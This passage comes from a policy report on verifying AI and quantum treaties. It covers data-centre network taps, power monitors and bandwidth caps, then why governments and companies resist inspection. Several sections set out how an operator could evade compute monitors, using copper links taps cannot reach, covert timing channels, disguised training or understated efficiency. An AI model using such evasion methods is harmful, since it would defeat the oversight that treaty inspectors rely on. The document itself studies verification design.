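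The biggest gap is inside the rack. Chips in a 72-chip Blackwell rack communicate over copper wires, which a glass splitter can't tap. Cankaya expects copper taps to need the manufacturers' help and at least a year of preparation before production could start. One rack could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about 200 days without its gradients ever crossing an optical tap. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take the same rack about 55 years, so the gap matters much more for a strict cap than for a mild one. The gap is wider in Google's data centres, where more than 9,000 chips can form a single group, so taps placed only between groups could miss an entire training run of the largest kind.

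An operator could also hide messages in the timing of data packets or in their headers. Equipment at the building's edge can rewrite the headers and even out the timing, but Cankaya estimates that about 100 bits a second could still get through. At that rate, a terabyte of model weights would take roughly 2,500 years to leave the building. However, an operator could still send in about a megabyte a day, which is enough for the instructions for a secret training run. Cankaya's figure is a rough estimate that nobody has checked against real data-centre traffic.

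### Power monitors

Power monitors measure the electricity that individual chips or servers use. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested one on a GPU, the most common kind of AI chip. He recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training with a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a power cable and senses changes in the current without touching the wire.

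Kimpson's software learned only what the permitted work, idling and inference, looked like and flagged anything else, so it needed no examples of forbidden training. When he tried five ways of disguising training, the software still flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the training samples. In a continuous test, he hid training by alternating it with permitted inference. The software caught all 188 attempts, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

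This result is better than Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024. But Kimpson chose the five disguises himself, and a government could spend years looking for one he didn't test. Even against the alternating disguise, 188 successes out of 188 are consistent with a true miss rate of up to 1.6 per cent.

False alarms would be a more immediate problem. At one per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and look for many at once, since a large training run needs many chips. If each false alarm lasted three seconds, only about nine or ten chips would be giving a false alarm at any moment, and a run on 144 chips would stand out. This works only if the false alarms are independent, but a software update to a permitted chatbot might change the power use of every chip at once.

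The monitor also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of idle time, so anyone would notice the mistake. But when the recording secretly included training, the monitor could later miss hidden training without raising any alarm on permitted work. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and confirm what the chips were running. Scher and Thiergart suggest temporary access to the operator's code for this purpose.

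Baker and colleagues would use power readings differently, to check that the declared jobs account for all the work the chips could have done. The example site has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors confirmed 95 per cent of them, the remaining 3.6 million would be enough for ten runs of 10²⁴ operations, each needing about 346,000 chip-hours. To rule out even one such run a month, inspectors would have to confirm about 99.5 per cent.

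An operator could also hide work by understating how efficiently a job runs. If it declared that a job ran at 30 per cent of the chips' top speed when the job actually ran at 40 per cent, the job would finish in three quarters of the declared time, leaving a quarter for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues therefore say researchers still need better estimates of how efficiently a job can run and how much power it should draw.

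### Limits on bandwidth between groups

Inspectors could instead make large training runs impractical by limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow link to the outside. The link would carry enough text to serve users, but would be too slow to share the gradients needed to train a model across several groups. They think operators could do this with minor changes to existing equipment. Inspectors would need physical access to check the cables, but no access to the code.

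If each group has a link of one gigabit a second, 128 H100s serving a chatbot would use about 40% of its capacity, going by Cankaya's traffic figures. To train a model with a trillion weights, the groups would have to exchange corrections of about two bytes per weight, or two terabytes, at every step. Each exchange would take 4.4 hours, so the exchanges alone would take about five years over a run of 10,000 steps.

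The limit would be far weaker against newer training methods that exchange corrections less often and compress them. If a developer compressed the corrections a hundredfold and exchanged them only once every hundred steps, the exchanges would take 4.4 hours in total instead of five years. The model might learn less well, but a state breaking a treaty might accept that. Negotiators could tighten the limit by removing the extra data sent with each word, which makes up most of the traffic. A link 60 times slower would then still carry the text, and the compressed exchanges would take 11 days, which would inconvenience the state but not stop it.

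A group can also train a model by itself. A group of 128 H100s would take 62 years to perform 10²⁶ operations but about 227 days to perform 10²⁴. Under the strict cap, groups would have to be much smaller, and the largest models might no longer fit in one group.

| Method | What it records | What the inspector learns | Approximate cost | Maturity in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tap at the building's edge | Hashes of traffic in and out | Whether requests and answers match the declaration | 0.01% of the data centre's cost | Similar devices in use at stock exchanges |
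| Tap on storage links | Hashes of files that chips load and save | Which models and training data the chips use | 0.3–0.5% | Design study |
| Tap between groups of chips | Random samples of traffic | Whether the groups are training together | 0.2–1.5% | Design study, with no solution yet for copper |
| Power monitor | Current drawn by each chip | Whether the work resembles the permitted work | 0.3% of the chip's price, assuming $100 each | Laboratory test |
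| Bandwidth limit | Nothing, though inspectors check cables and link speeds | That groups cannot exchange gradients quickly | Little equipment, but no large permitted training | Minor changes to existing equipment |

### Prototypes in 2026

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is combining these instruments in a pilot system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*. Network taps record the traffic, and software repeats some of the computations and compares the results. The firm is also working on power analysis and on ways to prove that an operator has wiped a chip's memory.

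Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring equipment. The team controls the test plan and publishes its failures as well as its successes. This will be a harder test than Kimpson's because the people designing the evasions did not design the monitor.

The field is still small. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that just over 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how outsiders could gather trustworthy evidence about AI systems. The topics included analogue sensors. Amodo's pilot covers one rack, while the example site has 1,389. Monitoring equipment that works on one rack may fail when thousands of chips share the same network.

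### Where the main studies agree and differ

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features inside the chips, network taps, analogue sensors such as power monitors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They argue that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. If each layer missed a given violation half the time, and the failures were independent, all six together would miss it only 1.6 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for three layers. The 1.6 per cent rate is not yet achievable, because Baker and colleagues expect states to find ways around the three technical layers until those layers are much more developed. The failures might not be independent either, since taps and power monitors both depend on the same guards and on trusted computers to analyse the data.

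Baker and colleagues think features built into chips could eventually give the most precise evidence, although the chips in use today might need replacing. Cankaya would give very low priority to designing advanced chips that two rival states could both trust. He points out that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build mutually trusted electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. He would instead have each side use its own processors to check the other's results. His objection seems strong for the next few years, because taps can go into existing data centres, while new chips take years to design and make.

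The Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, sorts agreements by whether states could verify them today or only after five years of serious effort. States could already use existing hardware to verify some agreements, such as one to pool resources for a shared goal. The inspectors discussed here would be checking rules on what data centres compute, including any cap on training, and those rules are in the five-year group. Verifying them would require special monitoring equipment in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides had examined and trusted.

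MIRI's researchers think states would accept much more intrusion and could therefore start sooner. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuing access to the chips at first, then reduce the number of inspections as tamper-resistant monitoring improved. The Oxford report assumed that militaries and intelligence agencies would use some of the chips, and that a treaty might have to cover those too. The two groups disagree more about how much access governments would tolerate than about the technology.

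All these studies conclude that verification is feasible in principle and that the best instruments are not ready, but they are not independent because some of the same people worked on them. Miles Brundage co-wrote both Baker and colleagues' paper and the Oxford report. Aaron Scher worked on both the Oxford report and MIRI's, and Mauricio Baker contributed to Cankaya's study of network taps.

Inspectors with physical access can count chips, trace cables and check seals without new instruments, but they would need such instruments to find out what a running chip is computing. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, with inspectors and satellites checking that they stayed off. The new instruments would allow the data centres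 to reopen. A shutdown would be expensive, but inspectors could verify it with ordinary meters. Two racks running secretly would add only 0.14 per cent to the power use of a busy site, but they would show up as about 310 kilowatts in a building that should be using almost none.

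## Why governments resist: state secrets and fear of espionage

Chip counts, network taps and error-rate tests all require a government to let foreigners into the building, and governments often refuse. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that even a state that is keeping the rules may have good reason to refuse, because an inspection thorough enough to prove its compliance may also show a rival how to attack it. Rivals, however, tend to conclude that a state that refuses is hiding a violation.

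### The transparency-security trade-off

Two states that agreed to stop an arms race would both save money. They rarely agree, and fear of cheating is only part of the reason, because a state can dispel that fear by opening its territory to inspectors. Coe and Vaynman built a mathematical model to work out when a state would be willing to let inspectors in.

The model has an arming state, which could build a forbidden weapon in secret, and a monitoring state, which wants to prevent this. A deal saves them the cost of an arms race, and the monitoring state can use the savings to reward the other for complying. The reward ends if the monitoring state discovers a secret programme. If future payoffs count as much as present ones, the arming state will comply when

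[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes it if it hasn't succeeded. *S* is the total saving from the deal, *G* is how much better off the arming state is if it succeeds than if it is punished, and *k* is the cost of the programme. The left side is what the arming state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

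Suppose that λ is 0.1, *S* is 10, *G* is 80 and *k* is 1 (these figures are invented). The right side is then 7, so τ must be at least 67 per cent. If satellites exposed the programme only 30 per cent of the time, they would not be enough, and the arming state would have to admit inspectors. If the weapon mattered less and *G* were only 30, τ would need to be only 11 per cent, and the satellites alone would be enough.

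Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. They also derive a maximum, the security requirement, because inspectors learn about more than the forbidden weapon. If inspectors learn enough about the host's defences, the monitoring state will gain more by attacking than by keeping the deal. In the first example, if that happened once τ passed 50 per cent, no level of inspection would satisfy both requirements and the two states could not agree. If it happened only above 90 per cent, any level between 67 and 90 per cent would work. Without the security problem, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

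### When the trade-off is severe

The trade-off is worst when inspectors have to look closely at many places that contain other secrets. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it in the dockyard. They failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspectors in factories and depots. Britain opposed such visits partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, which a minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". The government feared that France would lose faith in British protection if it found out.

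*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) sorts 24 military technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses and by how widely armies and industries use them. The table gives examples.

| | Few uses | Many uses across the military and economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range ballistic missiles: few obstacles to inspection | Warships and aircraft: treaties that relied on spying, satellites or restricted visits |
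| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: treaties with intrusive inspections | Cyber and anti-satellite weapons: no effective limits |

States accepted inspections of civil nuclear plants because the inspections revealed little about the rest of their armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe put AI in what they call the "dead zone", where a technology has many uses and it is hard to recognise whether its purpose is military or civilian. Quantum computers probably belong beside nuclear technology for now, since their purpose is hard to recognise but they have few uses. They would move towards the dead zone if operators install them in ordinary cloud data centres, as Hoefler and Troyer expect.

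### Secrecy about code-breaking

Most weapons influence a rival only if the rival knows about them. Coe and Vaynman therefore assume that a state reveals a new weapon as soon as it has one, to strengthen its bargaining position. A code-breaking quantum computer, by contrast, is most useful while its targets don't know it exists, because they will change their encryption once they find out. During the Second World War, Britain read German messages encrypted with the Enigma machine and kept most of this secret until the 1970s. Before attacking a convoy that the messages had revealed, Allied commanders often sent a reconnaissance aircraft so that the Germans would think it had found the ships.

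Declaring a code-breaking computer under a treaty would warn every target at once. The owner could still read traffic it had already recorded, but would lose access to new messages as its targets changed their encryption. An inspection could do more damage, because the control logs might reveal whose keys the owner had attacked.

A state without a code-breaking quantum computer might also be reluctant to allow inspections. If inspectors confirmed that its best machine was far from breaking a code, its rivals would know they could take their time replacing old encryption. Britain had a similar problem in the 1930s, when its stores were nearly empty.

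How much a state loses by admitting inspectors depends on timing. Before any state has a code-breaking quantum computer, treaty members would give up only a possible future advantage. A state that already had one could dismantle it before joining, as South Africa did with its nuclear bombs before it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. South Africa admitted to the bombs only in 1993. Keeping a code-breaking computer secret will also become less valuable as governments and companies switch to encryption designed to resist quantum attack. Resistance to inspection is likely to be strongest between the first working machine and the end of that switch.

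### Military work in AI data centres

Inspectors in a data centre might learn secrets unrelated to the treaty. A cloud company could be running a public chatbot, an army's planning software and an intelligence agency's translation model in neighbouring halls. Inspectors who traced every power cable and optical fibre, as they must to rule out hidden chips, would learn which halls the agency used and which outside sites it connected to. They might also ask to see code. Vaynman and Volpe expect states to refuse, because even limited access to an algorithm could reveal something about other military systems or commercial products.

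A visit could also help someone steal model weights. At one gigabyte a second, a computer could copy a terabyte of weights to a portable drive in 17 minutes. Guards can keep visitors away from the machines and search visitors as they leave. It would be harder to stop an inspector from noticing how the site protects the weights or which employee might accept a bribe. Someone planning sabotage can already see cooling units and transformers in satellite images, but could learn from a visitor which ones have no backup.

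Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, thinks with preparation these risks would be no worse than those nuclear rivals accepted. Nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where they based nuclear weapons. Most data centres' locations are less sensitive than that. But his argument assumes that inspectors will have instruments, still in development, that can check AI chips without exposing data or software.

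### Spying through UN inspections in Iraq

The best-documented case of espionage through inspections comes from Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. In 1996 American technicians installed equipment that sent pictures from UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi sites to its headquarters in Baghdad. American officials said the technicians also hid antennas in this equipment to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*.

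Gellman (1999) reported in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N* that the US spying operation lasted three years and that UNSCOM neither authorised it nor benefited from it. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman replied that everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM, but would not comment on whether the operation had been kept from UNSCOM.

The United States also ran a separate eavesdropping operation to help UNSCOM. The Arms Control Association reported that the United States passed on the intercepts that concerned disarmament and kept the rest. American officials blamed Iraq for this, because the same organisations guarded both its illegal weapons and its regime. The defence has some merit, but this overlap also meant that Iraq could not open those organisations to inspectors without endangering its leader.

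Saddam Hussein had reason to worry about inspections. Coe and Vaynman recount that the United States was helping his domestic opponents to overthrow him, and that the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but a visit would also reveal how his guards protected him. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether inspectors' requests would threaten the regime. The visits Iraq obstructed were almost all to sites connected with his security.

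Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but senior American officials took its obstruction as evidence that the programmes continued. Their suspicion was understandable, because Iraq had hidden most of its biological weapons programme for years and inspectors uncovered it only after Saddam's son-in-law defected. Coe and Vaynman argue that without the trade-off, Iraq could have accepted full inspections and avoided the 2003 war. That may be too confident, since they also say that Iraq planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended.

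Inspectors' equipment could be even more useful to spies in an AI data centre, where a transmitter hidden in a network tap would have access to everything on the cable. The host would want to build the tap itself or take it apart, but the inspectors would then have to check that the host had not altered it.

### Iran and the IAEA

Iran makes similar accusations against the IAEA, with much less public evidence. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Later that month, 221 of the 223 members of parliament present voted to suspend cooperation with the agency, according to JURIST's *Iran president signs law suspending cooperation with International Atomic Energy Agency*. Iran Daily reported that the law barred inspectors, new cameras and reports to the agency until Iran's nuclear sites were secure. According to Iran International, parliament accused the IAEA of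 supplying intelligence that helped the attackers, and one senior lawmaker said that "suspicious espionage chips" had been found in inspectors' shoes.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. In August, Iran's atomic energy chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that inspectors could not visit the damaged sites without an approved procedure for wartime inspections (PressTV, *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established*, 2026). In November, he accused the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, of passing information to Iran's enemies (Prensa Latina, *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries*, 2026). At an IAEA meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran was still refusing inspections at the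 end of the month (ANI, *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes*, 2026).

Nobody has shown publicly that the IAEA gave secrets to Iran's attackers, who also had their own sources. But an inspection agency can expose a country's secrets even if none of its staff are spies. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) described the contents of a confidential IAEA report on the day the agency sent it to member states. Iran had complained to the agency about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. An inspector who knew where Iran kept its uranium could be very valuable to anyone offering such a reward.

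Iran also has a great deal it could hide. The IAEA has been unable to verify 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium since the 2025 bombing, though it should normally check such material every month. Grossi has said that Iran could make as many as ten bombs from it. Iran had told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan just before the war, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began. They still don't know exactly where the plant is. Iran would have reason to refuse inspections whether it feared another attack or was building a weapon, so we can't tell which is true from the refusal alone.

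Coe and Vaynman thought Iran's 2015 nuclear deal got the trade-off about right. Inspectors could closely monitor reactors and centrifuge plants, but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman judged that visits to the civil sites would reveal little else that mattered to Iran's security. That judgment looks too optimistic after the 2025 attacks on Iran, because the main targets included enrichment plants that the deal had opened to inspectors. A government that thought a rival might bomb its AI data centres would have the same reason to keep inspectors out, even if the centres did no military work.

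### The American exclusion and the end of New START

Countries that demand inspections also protect their own secrets. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon before 1991 despite IAEA inspections, so governments later strengthened the system with Additional Protocols, which open more kinds of site to inspectors and make undeclared sites easier to investigate. The American version, in force since 2009, contains a national security exclusion that lets the United States refuse access to activities "with direct national security significance", or to associated locations and information. The United States decides for itself when the exclusion applies. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, lets a host limit what inspectors see but does not let it exempt a whole site on its own authority.

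The exclusion does little harm to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which already recognises the United States as a nuclear-armed state. It would do far more harm to a treaty limiting American and Chinese machines, because violations would be most likely at the excluded sites. An intelligence agency's quantum laboratory would obviously be one such site. If a state had a million H100 chips and excluded 3 per cent of them as military, those 30,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 100 days.

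Governments can also withdraw access they have already granted. New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side to inspect the other's bases. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the inspections ended. The two countries paused them during the COVID-19 pandemic, Russia refused to resume them in August 2022, and in February 2023 it suspended the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine. Vladimir Putin also accused the West of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and called it absurd to let Americans inspect them. Both countries said they would stay within the limits, but neither could send inspectors to check, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

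The United States and Russia negotiated New START and carried out inspections under it for about a decade despite their mistrust. The treaty became unworkable when the United States was arming Ukraine in its war with Russia. An AI treaty between the United States and China would face the same risk in a crisis over Taiwan, so its members would need a way to monitor compliance from outside that could continue after inspectors had left.

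### Inspections that rivals accepted

The strongest evidence against pessimism is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The treaty needed inspections because the missiles sat on mobile launchers, which could evade satellites by moving at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, American negotiators asked for access to any missile-related site at any time, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials then concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods.

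In the second round, which began in 1985, the Americans asked for access to only one production plant. They also devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. Soviet political leaders decided that their military opposed inspections mainly to conceal bureaucratic waste and incompetence. Inspections might embarrass the generals but would do little to weaken the country. The final treaty allowed intrusive inspections but ended them after a fixed period to limit what each side could learn.

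A change of leadership may also have helped. Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in 1985, shortly before his country's position changed. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that political change at home can persuade a state to take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification, even if it expects deception.

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) went further. Wasil and colleagues describe routine visits, short-notice inspections of suspicious activity, and inspectors who stayed permanently outside certain factories and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a banned item. A US agency inspected Russian sites and escorted Russian inspectors around American ones. Baker finds no known major failure in the INF, START or New START systems, although only a few states are known to have attempted serious violations of any nuclear treaty with strong verification. He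 adds that each of the strongest systems followed a weaker one. For example, the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range missiles, which mattered more.

Reciprocity made these inspections easier to accept, because a country that abused its visits could expect the other side to respond in kind. It was also fairer than the arrangement Iran objects to, in which Iran has no right to inspect the countries that bombed it. But it did not remove the risk. Coe and Vaynman find that the trade-off persists when both sides can arm and inspect each other, and equal inspection rights don't always expose both sides equally. American officials believed their open society already gave the Soviet Union an advantage, so the United States had more to gain from inspections.

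Negotiators could copy the INF approach by keeping inspectors and instruments at the edge of a data centre, where they would see less of the work inside. However, a missile has to leave the factory before an army can use it, while a forbidden AI model can stay in the building where the developer trained it. Instruments at the edge would therefore have to detect the model's training or use, which is harder than scanning a large object at a gate.

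### Separating military from civilian sites

Governments could reduce the risk by moving secret work out of buildings that inspectors visit. Physical separation is one reason that nuclear inspections were acceptable. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors working for the IAEA would steal industrial secrets, but they did not mention any danger to military secrets outside the nuclear programme. They also thought that letting the Soviet Union confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb would reduce the Soviet Union's incentive to attack.

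Armies and intelligence agencies could likewise stop using commercial data centres and run their AI models on separate chips. They would lose some of the savings of shared facilities, but inspectors could then examine the commercial sites with less danger to national security. The same approach could work for a company that builds both commercial and secret military quantum computers, if it kept the two projects in different laboratories.

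The closed military sites would then be the obvious places to cheat. A treaty could limit the number of chips at each one and let inspectors count deliveries at the gate without seeing the work inside. This might be acceptable under a cap of 10²⁶ operations, which 1,000 H100s would take about eight years to reach. It would not work under the strict cap of 10²⁴, which the same chips could reach in about a month. A quantum treaty might work better at closed sites if each held a machine well below the qubit limit, but inspectors would still need a way to confirm the machine's size.

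### Whether nuclear treaties are the right model

Horowitz and Kahn think the nuclear comparison fails for reasons that better inspection procedures would not address. AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, which provides less than 10 per cent of the world's energy. It also has no essential ingredient as easy to control as enriched uranium or plutonium. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have taken them to China despite export controls, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. A country with even one crude nuclear weapon has a major strategic advantage, whereas the advantages of AI increase gradually as it improves.

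Their first and third points describe features of AI that make the secrecy problem worse. If AI is useful throughout an economy and an army, inspectors will keep encountering unrelated secrets, which is also why Vaynman and Volpe expect AI treaties to fail. And if every improvement brings some advantage, a state may be tempted to cheat slightly, and detecting that requires closer inspection. Their second point is less decisive for the next few years, because only a few factories can make the most advanced chips. Code-breaking quantum computers fit the nuclear comparison better than AI does, since a machine that cannot quite break a key is of little use to a spy.

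Horowitz and Kahn would rely on standards and existing institutions, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. This approach suits cases where countries want to follow the same rules, as they do in aviation, but it offers less protection against a government that secretly wants to break them.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states could also avoid intrusive inspections by restricting what they do with a technology instead of what they possess. An agreement might, for example, forbid AI-assisted cyberattacks on power grids but leave data centres unrestricted. States could respond only after an attack had done its damage, but they would at least notice a power cut, whereas they might never discover that another state had secretly broken their codes.

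## Why companies resist: trade secrets and commercial risk

Private companies own most of the chips that an AI treaty would cover, and many of the leading quantum computers. These companies already lose secrets to people they trust. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages about the chips, networks and software in Google's AI data centres. Ding, who had ties to Chinese technology firms, pasted the material into a note-taking app, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Treaty inspectors would be allowed to look at some of the same equipment.

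### How trade-secret law works

World Trade Organization rules require members to protect trade secrets for as long as they remain secret, and the owner doesn't have to register them. In the United States, a company can sue anyone who steals a trade secret or breaks a promise to keep it confidential. A court can order the person to stop using the secret and award damages, plus up to twice that amount if the theft was wilful and malicious.

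Trade secret protection can last indefinitely, but it does not stop a rival from using the same method after discovering it independently or working it out by taking apart a product they bought. A patent does protect against independent inventors, normally for 20 years from the application. In return, the inventor has to publish enough detail for a skilled person to reproduce the invention, and publication ends trade secret protection.

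Companies can lose trade secret protection once information spreads, as the film and electronics industries learned after programmers published a way round the encryption on DVDs in 1999. The body that licensed the encryption sued a man who had posted the program online. In 2004 a Californian appeal court refused to uphold an injunction against him because the information had spread so widely that it was probably no longer secret.

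A trade secret keeps its legal protection when a company shows it to an inspector who has promised confidentiality. If the inspector breaks that promise, the information may never be secret again. A court with jurisdiction can punish the inspector, but it can't make a foreign competitor forget what it has learned.

Quantum companies have to choose between patenting each invention and keeping it a trade secret. Kop (2026), in *The Nexus of Quantum Technology, Intellectual Property, and National Security*, warns of a swing between "stifling patent thickets", in which overlapping patents block newcomers, and "opaque trade secrecy". A company that prefers a patent may still be unable to publish, because the US government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret on security grounds.

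### What inspectors might see

The table sorts the main commercial secrets by whether a compliance check needs them.

| Secret | What a competitor could gain | Does the check need it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Quantum:** fabrication recipes | How to make better qubits | No |
| Calibration settings | How to run similar hardware with fewer errors | Only the dates and the resulting error rates |
| Error-correction software | How to get more logical qubits from the same hardware | Only if the treaty limits logical qubits |
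| True error rates | How far ahead or behind the company is | Yes, unless the treaty counts only physical qubits |
| **AI:** model weights | The model itself | No, though inspectors may need a hash to identify them |
| Training methods | How to train a better model on the same chips | Partly, to check how efficiently declared jobs ran |
| Training data | Material that was expensive to collect or create | Only to repeat a sample of the declared work |
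| Cluster design | How to make thousands of chips work together | Yes, to count chips and trace the links between them |

The limit negotiators choose largely determines how much companies must reveal. A cap on physical qubits would let a company keep nearly all its quantum secrets. A cap on logical qubits would expose more, because inspectors could enforce it only by learning the error rates and at least something about the error-correcting codes.

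True error rates are also commercially sensitive because several quantum companies are publicly traded, and a finding that a machine performs worse than investors believed could lower the company's share price. An inspector who knew the result before the public would have inside information. Companies in DARPA's benchmarking programme already accept this risk, but they joined voluntarily, under terms that keep their most sensitive data within the evaluation team.

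Model weights are the most valuable secret in AI and one of the easiest to keep from inspectors, who don't need to read them. Cluster design is harder to hide because inspectors have to walk among the racks and follow the cables. Much of what Ding stole concerned cluster design. Training methods are harder to protect than weights but easier than cluster design, since inspectors need to know something about them to tell whether an operator has understated a job's efficiency to make room for undeclared work.

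Some checks need very little information. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a proposal to send mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to reply in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, not what it is computing, so the method suits chips that are supposed to be idle. If a chip is allowed to be in use, running a permitted chatbot could equally explain a late reply.

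Kop argues in *Quantum Needs a Smarter Legal Control Plane* that a government restricting quantum technology should use the narrowest effective measure. Applied to inspections, this standard would require an inspector to explain why a qubit count was not enough before asking for calibration records.

### Why the chemical industry accepted inspectors

Under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors visit ordinary commercial factories, because many ingredients of chemical weapons also go into pesticides, plastics and inks. The chemical industry helped to write the rules. In 1989 its representatives met officials from more than 60 countries in Canberra and endorsed a ban. American manufacturers advised the negotiators in Geneva and took part in trial inspections, which gave them a chance, before the text was final, to find out what inspectors would learn.

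Chemical companies had good commercial reasons to cooperate with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Iraq had recently used chemical weapons made partly with Western supplies, and the companies did not want a reputation for arming dictators. The treaty also restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that stay outside it. When the US Senate was debating ratification in 1997, the American chemical industry association estimated that staying out would put $600 million of exports a year at risk.

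In return, companies got detailed confidentiality rules. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, classifies sensitive information at three levels and restricts who may see each. All staff sign a secrecy agreement that lasts five years after they leave. Inspections are also limited to 24 hours at many plants and 96 hours at those handling more dangerous chemicals.

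The OPCW has since carried out thousands of industrial inspections, and no major leak of a company's secrets is publicly known. But its secrecy agreements can fail. In 2019, internal documents about a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, became public, and an inquiry found that two former inspectors had breached their duty of confidentiality.

### Why the biological protocol failed

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. From 1995 to 2001, its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to declared laboratories, and investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001, the United States rejected the draft and the negotiations collapsed. The US ambassador, Donald Mahley, said the protocol would not improve verification and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

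American drug companies had lobbied against routine visits. A biotechnology company's main asset may be a strain of microbe that it has spent years improving, and a visitor who carried off a few cells could grow their own supply. Supporters of the protocol replied that practice visits had shown hosts could protect such secrets. The draft already let the host decide how much to show on a routine visit, but this made visits less likely to catch a cheat and so strengthened Mahley's other objection.

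Secret government work may have mattered as much as the drug companies' opposition. In September 2001, The New York Times revealed that American agencies had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb and assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment to study the threat. Officials said the projects were defensive, but inspectors might have disagreed. The Bush administration was also sceptical of arms-control treaties in general, so the drug companies helped to defeat the protocol but probably did not do so alone.

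| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Advanced AI | Code-breaking quantum computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What inspectors look for** | Listed chemicals, usually in tonnes | Organisms that can grow from a vial | Large numbers of chips, and what they compute | Qubits and their error rates |
| **What a dishonest visitor might take** | A sample, often of a product already on sale | A few cells of a valuable strain | Weights on a small drive, or a training method remembered | Settings and design details, but not a working machine |
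| **Commercial cost of staying outside** | Lost trade in listed chemicals | None | None yet | None yet |

AI shares features with both the chemical and biological precedents. Chips resemble industrial chemicals, since a violation needs many of them and inspectors can count them. Model weights are more like a microbe, because a thief needs only one copy. A quantum computer is closer to the chemical case, since a competitor who stole the design would still have to build the machine, which is very difficult.

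Negotiators can make staying outside a treaty less attractive, even though they can't make models harder to copy. Belfield proposes an agreement under which countries without certified regulation of advanced AI could not import advanced chips. This would give companies a reason to want their government to join, as the trade rules did for chemical manufacturers. It would work better on countries that import chips than on the United States, whose companies design most of them, or on China, which is learning to make its own.

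### What US law would require

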